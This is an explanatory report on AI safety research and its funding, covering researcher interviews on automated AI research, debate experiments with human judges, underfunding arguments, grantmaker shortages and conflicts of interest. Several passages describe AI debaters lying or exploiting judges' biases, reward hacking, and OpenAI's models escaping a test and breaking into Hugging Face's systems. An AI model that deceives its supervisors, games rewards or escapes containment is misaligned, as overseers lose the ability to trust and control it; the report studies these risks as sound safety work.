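*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research and whether they could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI ever faster without human help.

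Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make all the other risks worse, and feared that AI progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. These scenarios are less hypothetical now, since AI-driven research accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's research compute by July 2026.

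The sample isn't representative of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had written about the subject or attended workshops on it, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through professional contacts and recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and used Anthropic's model Claude to classify some of the researchers' positions. The interviews are most useful for understanding people's reasons, and the count of 20 out of 25 isn't comparable to survey results.

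Researchers mentioned money mainly as a reason for companies to release products. In ten interviews, they argued that companies would have to release their best models to earn revenue and satisfy investors. A startup founder said that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year. Researchers also described a trade-off between using chips to serve customers and using them for research.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was to stay ahead of competitors.

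Researchers at AI companies may have held things back in these interviews, even though the published study doesn't name them. McLean notes that contracts limit what researchers can say about a current or former employer, sometimes for life.

### Why researchers may favour safety work and not do it

AI researchers may want society to do more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. When Gates asked some researchers what they would change about their colleagues' attitudes to AI, 18 of the 41 who answered wanted their colleagues to care more about ethics or safety.

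People who told Gates why they didn't work on alignment mostly said they had other research priorities, interests and skills, or felt too far from the forefront of AI to contribute. Some wanted to see examples of the risks in existing systems, an objection that is probably weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face.

Almost all of the interested researchers said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive, before starting. Many had little prior knowledge of the field, since 76% of the full sample had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

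Many researchers also assumed that someone else, such as AI companies or governments, was dealing with the problem. If that's true, it's a sensible reason to work on something else. But few of them probably knew how small the field was.

Career incentives may matter most in universities. A researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that lab leaders encourage discussion of self-improving AI, while academics worry they'll "lose funding or something" for raising it. A doctoral student said people who bring it up risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

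This is weak evidence of a funding penalty, since it is a vague remark by someone describing other people's workplace. It also concerns intelligence explosions, one of the most speculative subjects in the field, and a university researcher who studies how to test chatbots may not face the same problem. Another explanation is that people who take these scenarios seriously leave universities for AI companies, as some interviewees suggested. This would make universities more sceptical even if nobody there lost a grant.

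Doubt about whether the work can succeed is harder to judge. Nearly all the specialists in the 2025 survey saw something worth funding, but they had already chosen to work in the field. They disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. A doctoral student choosing a topic for the next few years might reasonably avoid an area where experts disagree about whether progress is possible.

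To find out whether a lack of grants keeps people away, someone would have to ask them, and the studies mostly didn't:

| Study | Participants | What it asked about money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates's *Interviews* | 97 AI researchers, 2022 | No direct question; some heard an open question about what they would need in order to work on safety |
| McLean | 17 safety specialists, 2023–2024 | Nothing in the standard questions |
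| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 safety specialists, 2024–2025 | Whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress in a research area |
| Field and colleagues | 25 AI researchers, 2025 | None of the three main topics was research funding |

Only the 2025 survey's questions included a sum of money, and most of its respondents already worked on safety. None of the four studies asked mainstream researchers whether they would change research topics if offered a grant. A future survey could easily include this question and vary the amount between respondents to show how large a grant it would take.

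Higher salaries elsewhere are another plausible reason, but these studies' published findings contain little about them. The closest evidence is that five specialists mentioned a lack of funding for talented people. Researchers may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they chose a job for the pay.

The difference in pay may depend more on the type of employer than on whether the work is safety research. AI companies hire safety researchers too, so a well-paid researcher may not have to take a pay cut to work on safety. Universities and nonprofits, which rely on grants, are more likely to lose people to better offers.

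## The case for social science in safety research

AI companies train their models partly on people's judgements, so how well people judge affects safety. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that safety research therefore needs social scientists. Later experiments suggest that people can judge better after reading a debate between two well-informed opponents, but also that rhetorical tricks can sway them. Other researchers want social science because much of the harm from AI depends on how people and institutions use it. No published figure shows how much safety funding reaches either kind of work.

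### Why aligning AI involves studying people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. Instead, they consider asking people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and training AI systems on the answers, much as companies train chatbots on human feedback.

If people answered every question reliably, the remaining problems would all be in machine learning. But people have biases, and they often lack the knowledge a question requires, such as whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice. Some questions, like how to design the best transit system, take more thought than anyone can give them. Irving and Askell believe such questions can still have right answers, roughly the ones a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time,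 and if their biases were pointed out to them. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

Training can only approximate that ideal, and how close it gets may depend on how the question is asked. "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a worse answer on its own than alongside an argument about A and B.

Debate is Irving and Askell's main example of a better way to ask. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the systems for winning. The judge has to follow the arguments but doesn't need to come up with them. Irving and Askell hope that the most convincing argument will be true, because an opponent can expose a lie.

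Whether debate helps depends on the judge. A judge who drops a bias when a debater points it out will reach better answers than they would alone, but one who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias will reach worse answers and train the AI to supply more such arguments. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, but they call this an intuition and say it is unclear whether people are above it.

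Groups of judges can amplify strengths and weaknesses in the same way, by a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

This turns 60% accuracy into about 65%, but 40% accuracy into about 35%.

Finding out whether people judge well enough requires experiments on people. Most safety researchers are trained in machine learning, which Irving and Askell consider too little preparation for designing such experiments. They therefore call for social scientists, especially those who study how people think and decide.

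### Replacing the machines with people

In 2019 AI systems couldn't hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge, so that experiments could start without waiting for better machines. The experimenters have to know the right answer to score the result, but the judge must not know it. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the judge must be able to check at least one fact.

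Their prototype uses a photograph of a cat or a dog. Both debaters see the photograph, and one has to lie about it. The judge sees only the rectangles that the debaters draw to show where things are. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence that can't be a lie.

In their example, the photograph shows a puppy. The honest debater marks a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that a cat's head would then have to be in a spot where there is only brick, so the liar claims that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that the edge of the bricks would then run through a certain small rectangle, which is all one colour, and the liar resigns. Each reply narrows the dispute to a smaller area, until one pixel could settle it.

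The honest player won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result. A judge could demand that both players name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for an honest person and hard for a human liar, but an AI system might lie fluently at any speed.

They also had laypeople judge debates on theoretical computer science between two experts, one honest and one lying. In the first, even the layperson who had sat through the debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the liar. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but they show that a small change in the rules can matter a lot.

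Their main worry was that such experiments would make a method look safer than it is. If the debaters are poor liars, the honest side will win, but a trained AI may be better at lying.

### What it would take

Irving and Askell couldn't rule out that the work would need thousands or even tens of thousands of people, who would judge debates and answer questions millions, perhaps tens of millions, of times in total. Many social scientists would have to train the judges, compare them and decide whose verdicts deserve more weight. The paper gives no budget. In the post announcing it, Irving and Askell wrote that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

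In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, a million judgements would cost about $4.5 million and 20 million would cost about $90 million, nearly as much as the roughly $100 million that donors gave to fundamental safety research in 2025. Shorter tasks would cost less, but these estimates exclude the researchers' salaries.

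Single experiments are far cheaper. Liu and colleagues paid their 400 participants at most $2,000 in total, including bonuses for correct verdicts. That figure excludes platform fees and salaries. A lack of money to pay participants is therefore unlikely to be holding back small studies like this one.

### What the experiments found

OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team took up the work in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's aim as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators aren't experts themselves. *Cognitive Science*, a call for further research from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the flaws that OpenAI's human studies exposed. Dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with long arguments whose mistakes were too hard to find. The team proposed cross-examination to address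 the ambiguity, but later human experiments have not used it, and AISI wants researchers to test its benefit.

Later studies mostly compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions.

| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% |
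| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | AI | 78% | 80% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | AI | 57.6% | 48.8% |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the experiment Irving and Askell had in mind. The debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to get people who argue well, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04). Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. The advantage of debate disappeared when AI systems replaced the human debaters and advisers, partly because the AI systems of 2023 argued badly for wrong answers, so judges saw through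 dishonest AI advisers more easily.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were less accurate when weaker AI debaters argued the case. They needed five weeks and seven pilot experiments to settle on a procedure, and each pilot used up a set of questions, because a judge can't answer the same question twice. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists for this kind of slow work on experimental design.

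Those judges were missing information that the debaters had. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which judges may start with a false belief. The study recruited 507 people and used little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of an AI model raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

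The gain is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and a group that size guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and judges who switched answers at random would have moved up towards 50%. The study is decent evidence that debate can change the minds of people who are wrong, but weaker evidence that it leaves them reliable enough to supervise an AI.

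Voting produced the best results. Groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges got more weight, compared with 61.3% for individual judges in the same conditions. Condorcet's formula predicts about 67% for three independent judges of that accuracy. The plain vote fell short of this, probably because people who read the same debate make some of the same mistakes. Discussing the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

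Liu and colleagues tested whether debaters can exploit such mistakes. They generated debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's arguments to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Among 369 participants, verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten arguments (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical rewrite might have a smaller effect. But an AI system trained for months to win over human judges might shift verdicts much more.

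One way to avoid the weaknesses of human judges is to use AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate with an AI judge, which reduced reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly). With an extra round of rebuttal, a deliberately weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard one. In tests by Carro and colleagues, though, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

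If AI judges become reliable, safety researchers will need fewer human judgments than Irving and Askell feared. They will still need some to check that the AI judges reward what people would endorse on reflection. AI systems can now argue fluently, so the practical reason for using human debaters has mostly gone, but the case for studying human judges is as strong as it was in 2019.

### Harm that depends on how people use AI

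Irving and Askell want social scientists to help build a better training method. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that tests of a model can't establish whether it is safe, because the harm it does also depends on its users and the institutions around them. They call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the society that uses it, and they object to letting technologists alone decide which risks matter.

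Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a testing scheme the same year, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Testers would check, for example, whether a model produces false information, whether users come to believe it, and whether it damages trust across society. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing tests examined only the model.

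Suppose one chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 2% of its answers, but writes so clumsily that users catch half of the mistakes. A newer one is wrong in only 1% of its answers, but sounds so authoritative that users catch only a tenth of the mistakes. A test of the models alone would show that the error rate had halved, but the share of cases in which users act on bad advice would fall only from 1% to 0.9%.

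Some research of this kind is under way. The CIFAR-run research programme of Canada's AI safety institute is funding experiments on how well AI can correct factual misconceptions among English- and French-speaking Canadians.

Technical researchers have a good reply for the most severe risks. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, nobody should wait for data on how the public uses it. Some harms can happen without any users, as when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Technical researchers can also argue that narrow questions are easier to answer well. O'Brien and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving sociotechnical work out of their 2025 survey of specialists. They wanted a detailed picture of work on and around the model, and suggested that future surveys cover the rest.

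This is a strong case for testing models before release, but it doesn't show that such tests are enough. Even with weapons, the danger depends on whether a person with limited training could act on the model's help, and finding that out requires a study with people. For fraud, false information or emotional dependence on chatbots, the sociotechnical critics are right that testers have to look beyond the model.

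The two camps also overlap. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed published safety research and found much technical work on practical problems in current systems. They warn that presenting safety mainly as a matter of human extinction can drive away researchers with other concerns.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues raise a problem relevant to both arguments. Talking to AI systems may change what people value. If so, a company that trains a model on people's preferences is trying to match preferences that its own product is changing.

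### How much money reaches social science

No source gives enough detail to estimate social science's share of safety funding. Funders publish totals for programmes that mix disciplines, and companies don't publish budgets for the teams that study AI's effects on society.

The UK has the most visible public programmes. Its £27 million Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Their fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One of the three projects that AISI describes in detail is led by economists, who study how rules, incentives and information could keep AI systems under control.

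AISI doesn't say how much went to each field, and the number of projects isn't enough to work it out, because its 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If social science got a quarter of the £27 million, which is a guess to give a sense of scale, that would be £6.75 million, or a little over 1% of all the private and government safety funding counted for 2025.

The UK government also announced £8.5 million in 2024 for grants on "systemic" AI safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure that AI systems affect. These grants come closest to funding the work that the sociotechnical argument calls for, but they are also open to technical projects, so the full amount can't be counted as social science funding.

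Foundation money is also hard to categorize. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in its $40 million call for technical safety research. One of them, "reward hacking of human oversight", concerns AI systems that win approval by exploiting their supervisors' weaknesses. An even split would have given this area about $1.9 million, and researchers could spend all of it without running any experiments on people. Another area has "psychology" in its name, but it covers the psychology of language models.

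The share is probably small. Voudouris and colleagues write that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI. Two of the five work at AISI, which funds such research, so they have some interest in making this claim, but nothing in the published grant programmes contradicts it.

### How specialists rated these topics

O'Brien and colleagues' survey included several topics that need knowledge of people as well as machines. The scores are again importance multiplied by tractability.

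| Topic | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 10 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |
| Accommodating several value systems at once | 19 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 4 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Better ways to draw out people's preferences | 43 | 3.60 | 3.67 | 13.20 | 9–10 |
| Human–AI interaction and collaboration | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 | 4–5 |

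The two topics about values did best, but only four people rated each. About ten people rated debate and drawing out preferences. Those two topics ranked in the middle of the list, well above training on feedback from AI instead of people, which came 69th with a score of 8.68. Specialists in this area apparently saw more promise in improving human judgement than in replacing it.

Social science could also improve research on topics that don't mention people. Several respondents wanted researchers who design AI tests to borrow methods from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what it is meant to. Evaluation methods ranked 14th, and the 14 or 15 raters largely agreed.

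The survey can't show what specialists think of the sociotechnical argument. O'Brien and colleagues left out sociotechnical work by design, and they also had to drop all 20 topics under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because fewer than three people had rated each one's importance or tractability. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science. The absence of those topics from the ranking doesn't mean that respondents rated them low.

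## Whether the gap means safety is underfunded

In 2025, private investment in AI was about 610 times what donors gave to AI safety. That doesn't by itself make safety research underfunded, because the research may need much less money. The argument that it is underfunded has four premises: the risks from AI are large, research can reduce them, companies won't pay for enough of that research on their own, and extra money would buy useful work. The premise about companies is the strongest. Nobody has measured how much risk the research removes, and the largest funder said in 2026 that it had more money than its staff could give away.

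### What the next dollar buys

Whether a field is underfunded depends on what additional money would achieve, which a ratio of total spending doesn't show. Suppose a carmaker spends $1 billion developing a car and $5 million on its brakes, a ratio of 200 to one whether or not the brakes work. If they already work, another $5 million would achieve almost nothing, but if they fail on wet roads and two engineers have a promising fix, it could be the best money the company spends that year.

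A high ratio is still a reason to look for good projects. Funders tend to pay for the most promising work first, so a field that has received little money is more likely to have good projects that are unfunded.

Much AI investment also pays for data centres that serve customers. Safety research doesn't need as many data centres, but it does need some computing power. By the rough estimate for Anthropic, the company may have spent nearly $3 million on computing for each safety researcher in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Redwood Research's $36 million grant would cover about six researchers' computing for a year. Most safety projects need far less, but researchers outside the AI companies who want to train or study very large models could easily run short of computing power.

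### The size of the risks

Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt say the field overstates the danger. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman refers to "crank claims" that AI is about to destroy humanity. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026), Nafeez Ahmed suggests that AI companies use unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and gain influence over regulation.

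That motive is plausible for companies, but it doesn't explain the survey results. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5%, and academics were more likely to respond than people in industry. The critics are right that such numbers are guesses, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

The argument for funding can hold even with a much lower estimate of the risk. The $566 million that donors gave in 2025 breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.057 percentage points. If the chance of such a disaster is only 0.5%, research would have to reduce it by about a ninth. For a $10 billion disaster, the same money would have to lower the chance by 5.7 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. So a sceptic about extinction can consistently support the spending, but someone who expects only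 modest accidents probably can't, unless those accidents are frequent.

### Whether research reduces the risks

The economist Li Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Experiments show that particular methods work on particular problems. For example, debate training made a model cheat less on its tasks. Most specialists can also name areas where they expect $10 million to bring progress. This evidence is indirect, because it does not show how much the research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

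Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, each dollar buys more research, which is a reason to spend more, but solving a given problem may also take less money. His company benefits if people believe safety can keep up with its products.

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which could cancel part of the benefit. Gan's mathematical model of AI development gives a sense of how much. In its main scenario, a month of ordinary safety work lowers all later danger by about 8%. If a new safety technique lowers later danger by 5% but also brings every later capability forward by a month, the world loses a month of other safety work, and later danger ends up about 3.5% higher than without the technique.

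The possibility that safety research could speed up AI is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but a poor reason to cut the whole budget. A test for dangerous abilities or a study of how supervisors get fooled is unlikely to speed up AI by even a month. Techniques that make models more useful are more likely to do so, and companies already have reason to pay for them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). He wants the top companies to stop using their vast computing power to build better models. If he is right, a larger research budget wouldn't be enough without a slowdown. But a slowdown would also make research more valuable by giving researchers more time before each new model.

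### What companies will pay for themselves

The market pays for some safety research because AI companies have commercial reasons to do it. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files, and Mills reports that optimists about AI safety, including President Trump, point to the threat of civil or criminal liability. Companies may have spent roughly $0.9 billion on safety in 2025, more than all donors.

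The market still pays for too little of some kinds of safety research. If a general method for detecting deception cost $100 million to develop and saved each of ten AI companies $30 million, they would save $300 million in total, but none would save enough to pay for it alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to wait for the others to pay. A company can keep its method secret and sell it, but then fewer models become safer.

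Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. If the model of a company worth $100 billion does $1 trillion of damage, shareholders can lose only $100 billion, so they have no financial reason to guard against the other $900 billion. Insurance or strict regulation could supply some of that missing incentive, but neither would turn basic research into a profitable product.

Competition also discourages companies from spending on safety. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. The leading developers have to earn a profit on their share of that spending, so they must stay ahead of one another and of cheaper open models. A safety project that delays a release by a month can cost a company far more than the salaries of the researchers working on it.

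Donors should therefore ask what a company would have done anyway. If a foundation pays $5 million for a test that OpenAI would otherwise have bought, OpenAI saves $5 million and the amount of safety research may not change. Grants for general methods, outside checks and work that companies would rather not publish are less likely to replace company spending.

### Whether the field can spend more money well

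A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can spend well, given its people, projects and grantmakers. In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. The estimate rises to perhaps 70 to 90 if it includes programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs.

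Even so, the amount of money per grantmaker is striking:

| | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private giving to AI safety | $566m | $1,852m |
| Per grantmaker, if there are 60 | $9m | $31m |
| Per grantmaker, if there are 30 | $19m | $62m |

To keep the 2025 workload per person, the field would need roughly 100 to 200 grantmakers in 2026.

Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because staff had no time to evaluate them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, made the same complaint in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and wrote that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient had closed an open call for proposals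 so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations.

80,000 Hours heard about staff shortages from other major funders too. But it gets most of its funding from Coefficient, and all three of these accounts were meant to attract people to grantmaking, so the writers had some reason to stress the shortage.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates grants for the funder SFF, replied to Muehlhauser that he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators do research for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and why SFF should continue if it doesn't.

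Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient. Others had received a grant recently, and his staff didn't have time to look at them again. Some could spend more money usefully, but not usefully enough to meet Coefficient's standard.

According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient's standard is that each dollar should help people over 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A project could easily be worth funding by most people's standards and still not meet Coefficient's. Whether safety is underfunded therefore depends partly on what else the money could do. Coefficient might prefer to save it for a better safety project next year, or spend it on malaria.

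Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that the field needs many more grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is only about three organisations per grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that a better comparison would count everyone who could work on safety if they had funding. Finding those people and helping them start organisations takes much longer than renewing a grant.

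Abramovitch wasn't convinced. If the field has plenty of money but too few good projects, he argued, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a field lacks projects or people to evaluate them. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, described both problems when it was still called Open Philanthropy. He said a lack of staff had limited its grants, but when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

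The same figures partly support critics who call the field rich. Dividing the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 by Abramovitch's 1,400 people gives about $1.3 million per person. This overstates how well funded the field is, because the money includes multi-year grants and pays for courses and campaigns as well as research, but a general shortage of money is still hard to believe.

Some areas can still be short of money, though. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that the coming donations will arrive slowly and unevenly, so small donors who can act fast should support neglected projects before then. The theoretical work that the Corrigibility Research Fund supports is one example, since the fund turned down most applicants in its first round.

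Grants can also increase the amount of funding the field can absorb. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first group and now runs several groups a year of around 100 each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Outsiders can't tell how typical this success is, because funders naturally like to tell such stories and Hazell says that many of Coefficient's other successes are too sensitive to describe.

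Funders could also check grants less thoroughly, and Hazell's impression is that they are already doing so. This risks more grants like the $30 million that went to OpenAI in 2017, which another commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks looks fairly terrible in hindsight. Larger grants also save funders time, but then the recipients have to find the people.

A more promising idea is to split up the work. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that applicants now have to diagnose what the field needs, design a project, and put themselves forward to run it, while grantmakers have to judge all three. If specialists diagnosed the needs and designed the projects, grantmakers would only have to decide whether an applicant could carry them out. The essay also warns that no charitable field this young, with so little capacity to absorb money, has handled so large an influx. This suggests that results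 per dollar will fall for a while, though it doesn't mean the influx is harmful.

### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Safety groups increasingly rely on wealth from the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that his stake was likely to be worth billions when the company went public. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to charity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the company's May 2026 valuation, those shares would be worth about $48 billion, though the pledge isn't specific to AI safety.

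The connection already extends to investigations of serious incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient's money, to help investigate. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

Staff also move between these organisations. Bak-Coleman traced the funding and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that want companies to rely on independent evaluators. Page Hedley runs Guidelight, one of the member organisations. Hedley previously worked at OpenAI, a Georgetown research centre and Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Longview funds AI safety, and the other three have received money from charitable safety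 funders.

Bak-Coleman applies a test from the evaluator METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. If BP and Shell investors funded a charity that funded oil rig inspectors, most people would probably trust those inspectors less. Mills reports that safety groups already face such doubts. The same questions come up in Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

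Bak-Coleman documents relationships, but no case in which a funder changed an evaluator's verdict. Moskovitz has also said publicly that he worries Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control, which an investor protecting a stake wouldn't usually say. And someone has to pay evaluators who understand the technology, most of whom have worked in or near the industry.

Bias may be more likely in the choice of what to fund. A donor with Anthropic shares might gladly pay for better safety tests but hesitate to fund a campaign to halt AI development. Even if every test were conducted honestly, the field as a whole could then favour work that the industry finds acceptable.

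Safety funding could also shrink if AI share prices fell. Chen asked people familiar with safety funding about the chance that the leading AI companies' valuations or revenue would drop by around 80% within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but said their own guess would have been higher. If half of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 depended on AI shares, and giving fell in line with their price, an 80% drop would cut the total to about $1.1 billion.

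Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety money would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. That is partly right, but share prices can also crash while the technology keeps improving, for instance because cheap competitors take the profits. Safety groups would then lose money even though the risk had not fallen.

A separate argument for public funding is that it would make safety research more independent, even if the field's total budget is already large enough. Governments probably contribute less than $150 million a year, under a tenth of what private donors expect to give in 2026. Governments have their own interests, such as winning a technological race, but their budgets don't depend on one company's share price.

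### Proposals for a fixed share

One way around the shortage of grantmakers is to make AI companies fund safety research directly. In 2024 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, they count loss of human control over AI among the extreme risks and warn that safety research is lagging.

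This reasoning supports a larger share, but it doesn't explain why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. A third of what Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half of 2026 would have been about $3.2 billion, more than five times its estimated safety spending. That is also more than all private donors expect to give in all of 2026. "Ethical use" covers more than safety research, though, so part of the money could go to work on bias or privacy.

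A fixed share is attractive because safety funding grows automatically as companies spend more on research. If every company has to meet it, none falls behind its rivals by complying. It also doesn't need a grantmaker to approve each project.

Companies can meet the one-third target by relabeling other work as safety. A company with $6 million of safety work in a $100 million research budget could reach a third by reclassifying $27.3 million of product testing and feedback training. OpenAI's 20% pledge also shows how much the wording matters. A rule would need a definition of safety work, a measurement period and an auditor.

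The AI Futures Project has proposed a more elaborate version, with minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on which model a company may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. A tax would be simpler. Gan notes that Jones ends a 2025 paper on how much to spend to reduce AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, should fund safety research. A 1% tax on $100 billion of chip sales would raise $1 billion, but someone would have to choose the projects, and there is a shortage of grantmakers.

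### Gan's model of moving compute to safety

An AI company that devotes more compute to safety has to take it from other uses, and Gan asks whether it should come from customers or capabilities research. Gan models one company over 18 months, as its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At the start, the company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

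The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At each moment the danger is:

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk of having a model of a given ability in use, k is the risk of training a stronger one, and speed is how fast ability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is:

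P = 1 − e^(−H)

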